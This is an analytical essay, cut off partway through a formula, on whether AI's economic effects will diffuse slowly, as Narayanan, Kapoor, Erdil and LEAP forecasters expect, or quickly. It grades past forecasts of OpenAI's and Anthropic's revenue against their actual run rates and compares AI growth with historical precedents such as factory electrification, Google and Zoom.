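Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from a new model to an economic effect into four stages: invention, application, adoption and adaptation. Researchers train a more capable model, developers build it into a product, and people start using the product and learn what it is good for. Organizations then change their staffing, procedures and rules to suit it, and most of the economic benefit arrives only at that point. (Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, calls this last stage diffusion, a narrower use of the word than the usual one.)

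In a conversation hosted by the Internet Archive in January 2026, Kapoor used software to illustrate the stages. Language models could write code for about three years before Claude Code gave ordinary users a convenient way to use that ability. Programmers then adopted it quickly. But if a company's engineers write a hundred times more code, people have to review it and find out what customers want. The company might need ten times as many product managers, and would have to learn that by experiment. Kapoor expects the larger gains only after companies have changed how they review and test code.

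Reliability is a further obstacle in other industries. An airline or a nuclear plant may need a system that works 99.999% of the time, and Kapoor said that getting a language model from 90% to that level had proved very hard. Users are also slow to adopt new capabilities. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day, according to the September guide.

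The stages also feed back into one another. Second Thoughts argues that developers can improve a product only by watching people use it, and gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about twenty years. If that is generally true, slow adoption also delays improvements in the technology. Software is again a favorable case, because AI developers use their own coding tools every day.

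Patel argued that firms should find AI easier to take on than a new employee. Kapoor's example of legal services is the best answer to this. Even if a model could answer every legal question without error, rules against practicing law without a license might stop it from advising anyone, and an AI-run law firm would face the same rules. Litigation is also adversarial, so each side uses new tools against the other. When lawyers got software for searching documents, Kapoor said, the cost of that stage of a lawsuit went up, as each side tried to overwhelm the other with documents.

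This answer works well for law and medicine. It is weaker where no license is required and one firm can undercut another, as in much of software, marketing and customer support.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not publish dated scenarios, which they consider useful only to people who already expect superintelligence. They say 2027 will look much like 2025. They are firmer about jobs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they again called Amodei's warnings of mass white-collar job losses unlikely to come true, because new capabilities take time to affect the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that the economic data fit their view. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work AI had seemed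 likely to take over.

### How factories took up electricity

The historical case for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 used the example of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a shaft that ran through the building. Belts connected the shaft to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors usually replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and switch off one without stopping the rest. Doing this properly usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked.

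Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, cites David's figures on factory electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. That share reached half about forty years after the start of the electrical age. Manufacturing productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the increase to the new motors. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and puts the delay at nearly half a century.

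Factories used electric motors from early on, but not in a way that raised output much. Kapoor has overstated the delay by describing it as though there were no electrified factories for forty years. A share that rises from 5% to 50% in about twenty years grows roughly 12% a year. If spending on AI grew at that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would take six years to double their combined run rate, which recently doubled in about four months.

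Electricity may also be an unusually slow case. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010, from 15 technologies in 166 countries, that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but adopted newer ones faster. Their lag is the time until a technology arrives in a country. Chatbots arrived in most of the world within days, so this lag is weak evidence of how long firms need to reorganize. EY's *Tech disruptions can inform the economic impact of AI* puts diffusion at around ten years in the computer age, down from several decades in the 1800s. Ten years from ChatGPT's release would be 2032, much earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

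The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI, but he thinks the information technology productivity boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early, deserves equal weight. If AI follows that pattern, it could spread quickly and still add less to productivity than people hope.

### Erdil's revenue path

Narayanan and Kapoor say almost nothing about what AI companies will earn, but Ege Erdil (2025) discusses it in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had just helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he is hardly a sceptic about the technology. He thought AI would probably take about 20 years to automate all work that people can do remotely, and gave it a 30% chance of doing so within ten.

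His argument runs as follows:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide.
2. AI will have automated remote work when AI revenue reaches about $20 trillion a year. Erdil measured this with the sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, which cover AI companies and everyone else who buys the chips.
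3. If Nvidia kept growing at a constant rate, it would get there in seven or eight years.
4. Growth usually slows, so it will take longer. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation.

Since early 2023, Nvidia had been adding $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter. If that linear growth continued, full automation would be centuries away, which Erdil thought too pessimistic. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

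Under that rule, if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic starts out doubling *g* times a year, after *t* years it will have doubled *x* times, where *x* = ln(1 + 0.357*gt*) / 0.357. (The constant 0.357 is −ln 0.7, from the 30% decline.) At the start of 2025 the two companies had a combined run rate of $6.5 billion, which had grown 3.1x in the previous year, so *g* was about 1.6. The rule gives $29 billion at the end of 2026 and $120 billion at the end of 2030. The companies passed $120 billion around the end of September 2026, more than four years earlier than the rule implies.

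This test is somewhat harsh, because Erdil meant the rule for the whole AI industry, which grew more slowly than its two leading developers. But he expected growth to slow from the start, and it sped up instead. His broader claim, that he would be surprised if AI revenue doubled every year for eight years, is still open because fewer than two of those years have passed.

The $20 trillion threshold is more doubtful than the growth rule. It assumes that AI sellers collect the entire wage of everyone whose work AI can do. If they collected a tenth of it, the threshold would be $2 trillion. Restarted from today's $130 billion in revenue and 2.4x growth, the rule puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $20 trillion around 2054 and at $2 trillion in 2033. So the forecast's "multi-decade" timeline depends as much on the share of wages that AI sellers collect as on how growth slows.

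Erdil expects AI to remain expensive because he thinks AI that replaces remote workers will at first need at least as much computing power as those workers' brains. This would help justify the higher threshold. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as he guesses, all of Nvidia's data-center chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million brains. Twenty years of cheaper chips and spending of $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

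He also observed that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per H100 (a standard Nvidia chip) or equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far better. Revenue had grown only because companies had more chips. That no longer seems true of Anthropic. Kokotajlo expected its computing power to triple in 2026, and its revenue run rate grew ninefold in ten months. If he was roughly right, Anthropic now earns about three times as much per chip.

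### What LEAP's experts and superforecasters expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a regular survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Many are generalists with no stake in AI, so their predictions are probably the best available statement of the slow view by people who are used to having their forecasts scored.

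The table gives median answers from two rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, from late 2025, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, from April and May 2026.

| Question | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 8 | 80% | 80% | – |
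| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 8 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 8 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Capacity of the largest data centers, end of 2030 | 4 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three firms with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

Under LEAP's definition, an AGI system must be on sale to customers, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. AI could fail this test in a few professions and still replace a great many workers and earn trillions. Superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance and, if it arrives, a median date of 2047, which together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

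The question adds a further delay because it asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. After readers objected, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to correct how it presented another question that asked for a prediction of a vote rather than an event.

Still, a median in the late 2040s is far from Amodei's hunch of one to three years, and superforecasters are now slightly ahead of the experts. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

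No question in these two rounds concerned revenue. The closest one was about the market value of top AI companies per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. A company that hires quickly can become much more valuable without this ratio changing, so the forecast can't be converted into a revenue forecast. In their explanations, some respondents saw high valuations and data-center construction as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

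The data-center forecast conflicts with the fast view more directly. Superforecasters expected global data-center capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 86 at the end of 2030. Amodei's estimate implies that the AI industry will add about 100 gigawatts in 2028 alone. The two figures count somewhat different things, but that can't explain so large a gap. New capacity takes years to build, so the disagreement should become visible in construction before 2028.

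### A revenue path from the adoption forecasts

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that LEAP's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The superforecasters' figure is probably similar or somewhat lower, since the institute found that the two groups usually agreed in the early rounds and that the experts expected more progress where they disagreed.

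Turning this into revenue takes several more assumptions, so the result is a rough calculation that neither LEAP nor its forecasters have endorsed. *AI and Productivity Growth*, by St. Louis Fed economists Kalyani and Hogan (2024), distinguishes how much AI helps each user from how widely people use it. Multiplying the two gives the value of the labor saved, and AI companies collect some share of that value.

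- **Wages.** Erdil's inputs imply that US workers earn about $16 trillion a year. Mechanize uses $18 trillion, according to Fortune.
- **Hours.** AI assists with 18% of them.
- **Time saved.** Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, estimate that generative AI assists with 0.5–3.5% of US work hours and raises labor productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. This means it saves a quarter of the time in each assisted hour.
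- **Share kept by AI companies.** A fifth, which is a guess.

Multiplying these, $16 trillion × 18% × 25% × 20% comes to about $144 billion a year in the United States by 2030.

Mechanize puts the world's wages at $60 trillion, 3.3 times the American figure. If people elsewhere used AI as intensively as Americans, the worldwide total would be about $480 billion. A more realistic assumption is that they use it half as intensively, which gives $312 billion. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time, in billions of dollars a year.

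| Change | United States, 2030 | World, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 312 |
| AI assists with 10% of hours | 80 | 173 |
| AI assists with 35% of hours | 280 | 607 |
| AI saves 10% of the time | 58 | 125 |
| AI saves 50% of the time | 288 | 624 |
| AI companies keep 5% of the value | 36 | 78 |
| AI companies keep 40% of the value | 288 | 624 |

Setting all three to their high values gives $2.4 trillion worldwide, and setting all three low gives $17 billion, so the calculation can't show that slow diffusion rules out any particular revenue. But the unchanged estimate of $312 billion is a fair reading of what the panel's adoption forecast meant. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion in August 2026, so revenue would have to grow only about 11% a year to reach that estimate by the end of 2030.

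The 2028 estimate assumes that AI assisted with 3.5% of US work hours, the top of Narayanan's range, at the end of 2024, and that the share rises to 18% by the end of 2030, either in a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. The table compares the resulting revenue with the revenue implied by Erdil's rule and by the recent pace of growth, in billions of dollars a year.

| Path | Covers | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
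|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's adoption forecast | All generative AI | 105–145 | 140–185 | 180–230 | 310 |
| Erdil's rule, from the start of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 29 | 46 | 67 | 120 |
| Erdil's rule, from November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | – | 280 | 470 | 990 |
| Constant 2.4x growth | OpenAI and Anthropic | – | 330 | 800 | 4,600 |

On these assumptions, the market's revenue reached the level forecast for the end of 2028 more than two years early. Restarting Erdil's rule from today's revenue still predicts that growth will slow, but it raises the slow-diffusion figure for 2028 about sevenfold. Someone who now expects $470 billion in 2028 on slow-diffusion grounds is making a different forecast from Erdil's in 2025.

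### Whether events have overtaken the view

Forecasters on the slow side have underestimated how fast models improve. In Wave 4, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though on only 15 problems. In Wave 8, superforecasters expected that the longest software tasks AI could do with 80% success by the end of 2026 would take a skilled person 3.5 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

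This does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Asked in January whether a year of progress had changed his mind, Kapoor said he and Narayanan had expected rapid improvement when they wrote the essay. They had since written a joint piece with the *AI 2027* team, in which the two sides agreed about much of the next three to five years. Kapoor saw coding as a special case, because programmers like new tools, often automate their own work, and rarely work where a mistake could kill someone.

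Revenue is harder for them to set aside, because people have to adopt a product before they pay for it. The adoption forecast may still turn out right. Revenue could have grown faster than it implies because AI now saves more time per hour of use, or because AI companies keep more of the value. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown twentyfold since the start of 2025. If Narayanan's upper figure of 3.5% of work hours was right for 2024, more hours of use can't explain all of that growth, because AI would have to be in use for 70% of all work hours. Starting from the lower figure of 0.5%, the same growth would require only 10%.

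Agents make the forecast harder to use. An agent that spends a night fixing a company's software runs up a large bill without assisting anyone during their work hours. If agents produce much of the new revenue, the share of work hours that AI assists can stay low while spending rises, and a survey of employees would miss most of the AI use.

The September guide offers a different defense, that deployment is not the same as diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. Many only had it transcribe their notes, and the share who asked it for help with a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, they wrote, but had only about 200 million a year later. They would presumably say that a firm can spend money on Claude without yet having changed how it works.

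That is a reasonable point about productivity, and it fits the ordinary growth and employment figures Thompson cited in May. But it also means revenue could rise a long way without contradicting the slow-diffusion view. You and Bye think that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as people learn to use the existing technology. A believer in slow diffusion could accept that forecast if the industry reached a trillion dollars in the 2030s.

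Narayanan and Kapoor have not said what revenue by what date would change their minds. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong, and they think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the technology to hold back its effects. Erdil and LEAP's forecasters published numbers, which makes their views easier to prove wrong. The forecasts most directly about revenue have been too low so far, though the forecasters did not claim much precision for them, and the longest-range ones cannot be tested for decades.

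## How earlier forecasts of AI revenue turned out

Erdil's growth rule put the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic far too low, and people who expected much faster progress also guessed too low. Several of them published a number and a date in advance, so we can measure their errors and judge whether those errors help in choosing between the two views.

### The survey of 421 forecasters

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the answers. Most respondents leaned toward the fast-transformation view. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, though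 most of those had five years or less.

The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which measures machine-learning engineering on a scale where human experts score 1, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was somewhat too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low for OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% forecast, 73% actual). It was far too low only for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62% forecast, 82% actual).

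The revenue forecasts were further off. The median forecast for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks.

Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year instead of the run rate. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, misread the question this way and forecast $17 billion, admitting on the blog Planned Obsolescence to having "completely bombed" it. But Cotra's forecast was a multiple of the survey's starting figure, which was a run rate, so comparing it with $30.4 billion is still fair. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the run rate and only two clearly meant revenue for the full year.

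The outdated starting figure was a bigger problem. AI Digest gave the companies' combined run rate as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents said they expected revenue to grow 2–3x a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure can't explain the whole miss.

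Epoch AI attributes the error mostly to underestimating growth, which was about 4.8x. The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth look closer to equal when measured from the median forecast, which implied growth of 3.4x. That growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the underestimated growth for a factor of 1.4.

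### Forecasts for 2026

In early 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue run rate of $110 billion in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a combined run rate of about $130 billion, not counting any growth at Anthropic in November. Even without xAI, that is slightly above Cotra's median and well inside the range.

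The choice of accounting method doesn't change this grade. Booking Anthropic's cloud sales net would lower the total to about $125 billion, and booking OpenAI's gross, at the disputed $70 billion, would raise it to about $150 billion. Cotra mistakenly called $110 billion roughly a 5x increase, when it is 3.6x the $30.5 billion of December 2025. Revenue has so far grown about 4.3x, which is between those two multiples.

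The companies' own forecasts were lower. According to Epoch AI, which cited reports of what they had told investors, OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2x in 2026 and Anthropic projected 4x or less. Given their run rates at the start of the year, that comes to about $46 billion for OpenAI and at most $36 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, close to its budget, but Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October.

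Anthropic may have meant revenue booked over the year rather than its run rate. In that case 4x would be about $18 billion, and the company took in $16.3 billion in the first six months (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A budget is also probably more cautious than a best guess, for the reasons Amodei gave Patel.

OpenAI's October forecast of $70 billion or more by the end of the year was too high. FutureSearch noted that management had not said whether the target was gross or net, and that a gross target would mean a net figure in the low-to-mid $60 billions. Reaching even that figure would now take growth of about a quarter in December.

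### The crossover between OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2026, Epoch AI also extrapolated OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates by fitting a constant growth rate to each company's figures from the time it first reached $1 billion. The rates were 3.4x a year for OpenAI and 10x for Anthropic. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for that date was February 2026 to April 2027.

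There was some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year after July 2025, and a statistical comparison favored the version of the forecast with a slowdown by about seven to one. That version moved the date when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's to December 2026. One commenter on Epoch AI's note about the forecast thought Anthropic would grow 3–5x and be lucky to catch OpenAI by the end of the year.

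Anthropic's growth then sped up. On April 6 it announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, a week after OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year (Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*). Anthropic's figure is still higher after subtracting 10% for cloud resellers. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI at least four months before Epoch AI's central date, but within Epoch's interval.

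Epoch AI had called extending the trend lines from the crossover point an aggressive method. It put Anthropic at $70–76 billion at the end of October and OpenAI at $61–65 billion at the end of November, or $131–141 billion in total. The actual total is about $131 billion, so this forecast was much closer than the companies' own plans, which add up to about $82 billion. Anthropic did better than its trend line and OpenAI did worse, probably in part because customers moved from one to the other.

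### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that revenue had grown slightly faster than they had predicted. They had expected the leading company to reach a run rate of $18 billion in 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

Most of their other numbers were too optimistic. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than OpenBrain's did in the scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best model managed 74.5%. Overall they judged progress to be about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they raised to 75% in July 2026. Revenue was therefore ahead of the scenario during a period when progress as a whole was behind it. (Their November estimate of how much AI speeds up research has since moved ahead of the scenario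 as well.)

The figure for 2026 also looks slightly low. At its October run rate, Anthropic would have passed the $45 billion forecast for OpenBrain in late November, and it should finish the year with about $53 billion. OpenAI, which FutureSearch had in mind as OpenBrain, will probably finish near $35 billion.

The table sets these forecasts beside the results. Amounts are run rates in billions of dollars unless the row states otherwise.

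| Forecast | Made | Covers | Predicted | Result or latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Cotra | December 2024 | Same | 17 | 30.4 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company, 2025 | 18 | About 20 (OpenAI) |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company, revenue booked in 2026 | 45 | About 53 (Anthropic, estimate) |
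| OpenAI's budget | By early 2026 | OpenAI, end of 2026 | About 46 | About 50 (November) |
| Anthropic's projection | By early 2026 | Anthropic, end of 2026 | 36 or less | 81 (October) |
| Epoch AI's trend lines | Early 2026 | Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | August 2026, at 43 | By early April 2026, at 24–30 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | 110 | About 130 (October–November) |
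| OpenAI's management | October 2026 | OpenAI, end of 2026 | 70 or more | About 50 (November) |

### The dispute over $140 billion

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique from 2025, called the scenario's forecast of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 implausible because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. FutureSearch had estimated that OpenAI had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. This was the only part of its forecast that anyone could check at the time. The critic also doubted that OpenAI could dominate the market for agents as it dominated chatbots, since companies buy software differently from consumers and OpenAI had no large technical lead.

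The *AI 2027* team replied that the scenario described a plausible fast path, not their median expectation. They said $140 billion could even be conservative if AI agents became as good as the scenario supposed, but agreed that it would be a poor median forecast for someone who did not assume such agents. They added that OpenBrain stood for whichever company was ahead, not necessarily OpenAI.

The critic assumed the same agents and still disagreed. The critic argued that large software contracts often take longer to close than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals, and that the managers who choose software often don't use it themselves and care about things other than its quality. This argument about diffusion applied to the kind of customer that has since driven revenue growth.

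So far the critic looks wrong to have doubted the $140 billion figure but right to have doubted that OpenAI would dominate. To book $140 billion in 2027, Anthropic would have to grow about 2.3x during the year, slightly more than Goldman's estimate requires and roughly the recent combined pace. OpenAI would have to grow about 6x. FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models, against 31% for OpenAI. OpenAI's consumer revenue grew only 20% in the third quarter.

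OpenAI has also changed its forecast, which the critic had used as an upper limit. By February 2026 the company was projecting more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

The critic also expected OpenAI never again to raise as much money as it had in 2025. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company now has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Since OpenAI loses money every year, that money must have come from investors or lenders. But the company is struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering its target valuation, so the critic may have been right to worry about funding, but too early.

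### Why the surprise doesn't settle the dispute

Starting from $6.5 billion at the beginning of 2025, Erdil's rule also gives about $16 billion for the end of that year, which matches the survey's median and is about half the actual figure. Erdil and the typical respondent arrived at the same number even though they disagreed by more than a decade about how soon AI would do people's work.

The match is partly luck, because the respondents started from an outdated figure. Erdil's rule gives 2.4x growth for 2025, the median respondent expected 3.4x, and the companies' revenue grew almost 4.8x. Actual growth exceeded the respondents' forecast by about the same proportion as their forecast exceeded Erdil's. The result therefore somewhat favors the fast-transformation side, but less than it would if that side had predicted it.

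Patel once suggested that models were becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. The survey supports the first claim. Epoch AI pointed out that revenue is a counterexample to the second, because it grew faster than either group expected.

Accuracy on the benchmark questions didn't distinguish the two views either. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. People can agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly and still disagree about whether a high score means AI can do someone's job, which is roughly how Lifland and Erdil differ.

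Forecasters can expect high revenue without expecting fast transformation. Cotra predicted revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, but gave only a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then and thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo knew in February that revenue was ahead of their scenario, but they still expected coding to be fully automated later than in the scenario, Kokotajlo in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s.

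It is also hard to say how unlikely the slow side thought such revenue was, because Erdil is the only slow-side forecaster described above with a revenue forecast on record. Narayanan and Kapoor or LEAP's superforecasters might have guessed $16 billion for 2025 like everyone else, or half that.

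## Whether ordinary adoption can produce several-fold annual growth

Forecasters on both sides expected AI revenue growth to slow toward the pace of earlier technology companies, but it sped up. A few ordinary products have also grown this quickly, though usually from a smaller base and not for long, so the speedup is weaker evidence for fast transformation than it would be if none had.

### Companies that grew several-fold a year

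You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to more than double in a year. They cite Exponential View's observation that growth at software companies usually spikes, then flattens a year or two after the product finds its market. The table lists some exceptions.

| Company | Period | Annual revenue at the start | Growth multiple per year | What followed |
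|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2002–2005 | $0.4 billion | 2.5x | Averaged about 1.3x over the next twelve years |
| Zoom | Year to January 2021 | $0.6 billion | About 4x | 1.5x, then 1.07x |
| Moderna | 2021 | $0.8 billion | 23x | Flat in 2022, then fell by two thirds |
| ByteDance | 2017–2023 | About $1 billion | 2.2x | Slower growth |
| Nvidia | Year to autumn 2026 | About $230 billion | 2x | No slowdown yet |
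| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7x | 7.5x annualized to August 2026, then about 2.4x |

The Google figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, which reports finding no company in any industry or era that had grown as fast as Anthropic at the same size. Axios notes that Anthropic's run rate rose almost four times as much in one quarter of 2026 as Google's revenue did in those three years. That comparison is in dollars, which favors the larger company. Google grew 2.5x a year, about as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic combined have grown since August. Its growth then slowed without any shock, as search advertising took up a larger share of advertisers' budgets.

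Zoom and Moderna owed their growth to the pandemic. Zoom's revenue doubled in a single quarter of 2020, and Moderna's more than doubled in one quarter of 2021 from a run rate above $7 billion. Zoom kept most of its new business but ran out of new people who needed video calls, so its revenue leveled off at about seven times the pre-pandemic figure. Moderna's customers were mostly governments, which stopped buying once they had enough vaccine. AI's growth did not come from an emergency whose end would remove the demand. It is easier to imagine AI spending leveling off at a high figure, as Zoom's revenue did, once most programmers have a coding agent.

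ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is probably the best precedent for the slow-diffusion side. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) counted the years companies took to grow from $1 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion. Microsoft took 28, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance six. FutureSearch estimates that this time falls by roughly 40% per decade. If that trend continued from ByteDance, which reached $1 billion in 2017, a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, would need about four and a half years. OpenAI and Anthropic together should book more than $100 billion in 2027, four years after OpenAI reached $1 billion, which would put them only slightly ahead of the trend.

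The trend is weak evidence, because it comes from a few companies that FutureSearch picked for being fast, and the AI entry combines two companies. But it shows that record growth was getting faster for decades before companies began selling chatbots.

The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that an Epoch AI search found only seven US companies in fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within ten years. The fastest took seven years, and Google took ten. Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy reached $10 billion quickly but have never passed $40 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed a $10 billion run rate around the spring of 2025 and $100 billion in August 2026, about 16 months later. The fastest of the seven companies took over five years longer than that, and the difference between run rates and booked revenue can't explain so large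 a gap.

Nvidia is the only company in the table that has doubled its revenue from a base above $100 billion. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. But Nvidia gets most of that from selling chips to companies that build or rent out AI, so its growth is another measure of the same AI boom and can't show how fast an ordinary technology grows.

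Forecasts made in 2025 from precedents were too low. Battelle Media's *How on earth will OpenAI hit 129 billion in four years* (2025) compared OpenAI with Google and called OpenAI's projection of $129 billion for 2029 fantasy, because revenue would have to double every year for five years. OpenAI reached a $50 billion run rate in less than two of those years, and would now need to multiply its revenue by about 1.4 each year to meet the projection. FutureSearch compared ChatGPT's subscriber growth with Netflix's and Amazon Prime's, and OpenAI's business sales with those of Oracle and Salesforce. Its median forecast was a $39 billion run rate in mid-2027, which OpenAI passed at least nine months early.

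### Gains from rivals and gains from new spending

The earlier examples in the table are all single companies, and a single company can grow several-fold by taking customers from rivals, even in a market that is hardly growing. A company's revenue is the market's total revenue multiplied by the company's share, so its growth multiple is the market's growth multiple times the factor by which its share changes.

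Anthropic's run rate has grown 9x since the start of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 4.4x, and Anthropic's share of it rose from 30% to 62%, or 2.1x. Multiplying 4.4 by 2.1 gives the 9x. OpenAI's share fell to about 0.55 times its starting level, so its run rate grew 2.4x.

Some of Anthropic's gain in share came from customers who had never paid OpenAI, so the gain does not measure how many customers switched. But removing the whole gain also removes any switching, and that still leaves 4.4x growth in about eleven months. With 62% of the total, Anthropic can grow at most another 1.6x by taking the rest, so most of any further several-fold growth has to come from new spending.

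The two companies can also take business from other sellers of generative AI. Exponential View's estimates for the whole industry in June and August imply that it was growing only about 2x a year. That rate could be well off, because both estimates are rounded and close together in time. Still, Anthropic alone added about $18 billion between May and the end of July, which is most of the industry's increase. Other sellers probably grew little over the summer, and some may have shrunk.

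The closest precedent for a whole industry is the internet in the 1990s, when, by Erdil's account, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year. The recent 2.4x growth is only a little faster than an ordinary industry has grown before, but the 4.7x growth in 2025 was far faster.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

Economists often describe ordinary adoption with a logistic curve, also called an S-curve:

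R(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

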